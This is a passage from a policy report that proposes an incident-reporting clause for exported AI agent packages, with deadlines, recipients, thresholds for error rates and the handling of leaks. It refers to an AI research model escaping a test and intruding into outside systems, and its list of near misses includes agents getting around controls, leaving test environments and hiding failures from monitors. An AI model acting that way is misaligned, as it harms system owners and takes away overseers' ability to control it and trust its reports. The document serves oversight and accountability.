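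Within the EU, the same event could produce several reports. The developer might report to the AI Office, the host to its NIS2 authority, and the pharmacy to a data protection authority within 72 hours under the EU's privacy law. The Act has a separate duty for makers of high-risk systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so this duty may not yet bind anyone. A single developer can also divide responsibility between companies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary handles its European duties and an American one handles California's.

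Governments could share the reports with one another, but they need agreements to do so. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under such agreements. Most countries are poorly prepared for this, and Qiao and colleagues list cross-border exchange of risk information among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries they studied. In the Hugging Face case, Thailand's cyber response team issued a bulletin on July 31 that relayed OpenAI's public update (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)). Foreign governments should not have to rely on a developer's public posts to learn about such incidents.

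### A reporting clause for export packages

A certification scheme could close much of the gap by contract. Every member of the consortium, wherever it is based, would accept the same duty to report incidents as a condition of the certificate.

The clause should cover any death, serious injury, major disruption or large-scale denial of rights that the package may have contributed to. It should also cover any case where an agent enters a system without permission, even if it does no damage. Near misses would include an agent getting around a control, leaving its test environment, or hiding a failure from its monitors. Reasonable suspicion should be enough to require a report, without proof of cause or intent.

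The reporting clause has to cover internal tests. If it applied only to the certified model, OpenAI could have left out the research model that led the intrusion. The developer should therefore report any test in which one of its models reaches an outside system, and any near miss that suggests a fault in a model it has sold.

Whoever first suspects an incident would tell the consortium's anchor member, which would send the reports. The developer would report its internal tests directly to the certifier, because it may not want to give the details to an anchor member that also sells competing models. The consortium would have to write the same reporting duty into its contracts with local integrators, because officials may not know who the integrators are.

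| Stage | Deadline | Content | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 hours after the first suspicion | Product and version, known effects, what customers should do | Certifier, affected customers, anyone whose systems the agent entered |
| Notification | 72 hours | Likely cause, countries affected, other packages with the same fault | Also the exporting government and every government whose country uses that version |
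| Full report | One month | Cause, corrections, and when each company first noticed | Same, with security details in a restricted annex |
| Closing report | 60 days after the correction | Results of new tests | Same, plus a public summary |
| Near misses | Monthly, or 72 hours if other customers may be at risk | What happened and which control worked or failed | Certifier, which shares the lessons without names |

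The first three stages follow NIS2, which lets an organization send a short warning before it understands the problem. The text of the warning should be the same in every country. Each government would name one office to receive it at any hour.

After the full report, the certifier could question any member, demand records and order a new test. It would choose the reviewer and decide what to examine. Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't have excluded its own response from METR's review. Based on the answers, the certifier would restrict the agent, suspend its certificate or do nothing.

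People can only report incidents they notice, so the certificate should require the host to log the agent's outgoing connections. The certifier should also accept reports from victims and independent researchers. Hugging Face could then have sent its evidence to the certifier on July 16 without knowing which developer to ask.

### Too many reports

If consortia reported every mistake, the certifier would receive so many reports that it would stop reading them. An agent that wrongly refuses 0.3 percent of the ministry's 200,000 valid claims makes 600 such mistakes a year. With 330 similar customers, the certifier would receive 198,000 reports a year.

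For ordinary errors the clause should set a rate instead. The ministry could report any month with at least 75 wrongful refusals. If errors are independent and the true rate stays the same, a customer would reach that number by chance about once in 1,700 months, which is roughly twice a year across all 330 customers. If the rate doubled, the ministry would almost certainly notice within a month. The ministry will know only about the refusals that claimants appeal, so it would have to base these figures on past appeals.

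Near misses are harder to count, because a capable agent may try a blocked action many times a day. The monthly report could group attempts with the same cause. After a year, the certifier should drop categories from which it has learned nothing. Arnold and Llerena similarly expect that reporting some events will matter less once people understand them.

### Legal exposure

A company that reports a failure gives evidence to prosecutors and to anyone who wants to sue it. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI made the intrusion public. Google avoided two months of bad publicity by staying silent. Under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny, so requiring every company to report is fairer to them.

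Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The export clause should use the same wording. It should also treat a late or missing report as a breach of the certificate, but filing a report on time should never in itself be a breach. These terms would not stop a court in the pharmacy chain's country from using the report as evidence. Complete immunity would be wrong anyway, because harmed patients need some way to find out what happened.

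Companies may look less hard for failures if they have to report every one they find. Minimum monitoring requirements help reduce this risk, as does comparing a company's reports with those from victims and researchers. If outsiders keep finding incidents that the company missed, the certifier has a reason to inspect the company's logs.

### Leaks of security information

A detailed report can show others how to repeat the attack. If 20 governments receive the report and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent. The restricted annex should therefore go only to the certifier, the maker of the faulty software and people who need it to protect their systems. Everyone else needs to know which version to stop using and what to check.

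OpenAI's disclosure shows that this division can work. The company reported the flaws to the maker of the software its models had exploited, and notified the operators of other affected services directly. It could describe the incident to the public without first giving customers a working attack. The certifier might release more of the annex once the affected organizations had installed a fix.

### Exporters' reluctance to inform foreign states

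American companies may not want to tell foreign governments about weaknesses in their products. A government could use a flaw to spy, or help a local competitor by publicizing a failure. The US government may also prefer to keep a serious weakness secret while its own agencies protect themselves.

These reasons justify caution in the annex, but not withholding the warning, because the ministry needs to know that its agent may be entering other people's systems. The clause could let the exporting government delay technical details for a fixed period, such as 30 days, but not the instruction to disconnect an agent or switch to the fallback. A consortium would still have to obey a lawful order to keep silent, but the certifier should at least be free to mark the certificate "under review" without giving a reason.

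Some reluctance to report is commercial, because a company that reports ten near misses may look less safe than a Chinese supplier that reports none. Buyers can correct for this by putting the same reporting clause in every contract, regardless of the supplier's country, and by asking a company with no reports how it looked for incidents. The duty should also bind the ministry, which may be just as reluctant to admit that its agent has refused thousands of valid claims. If the ministry stays silent, the consortium should still be able to warn other customers about the fault without naming the country where it occurred.
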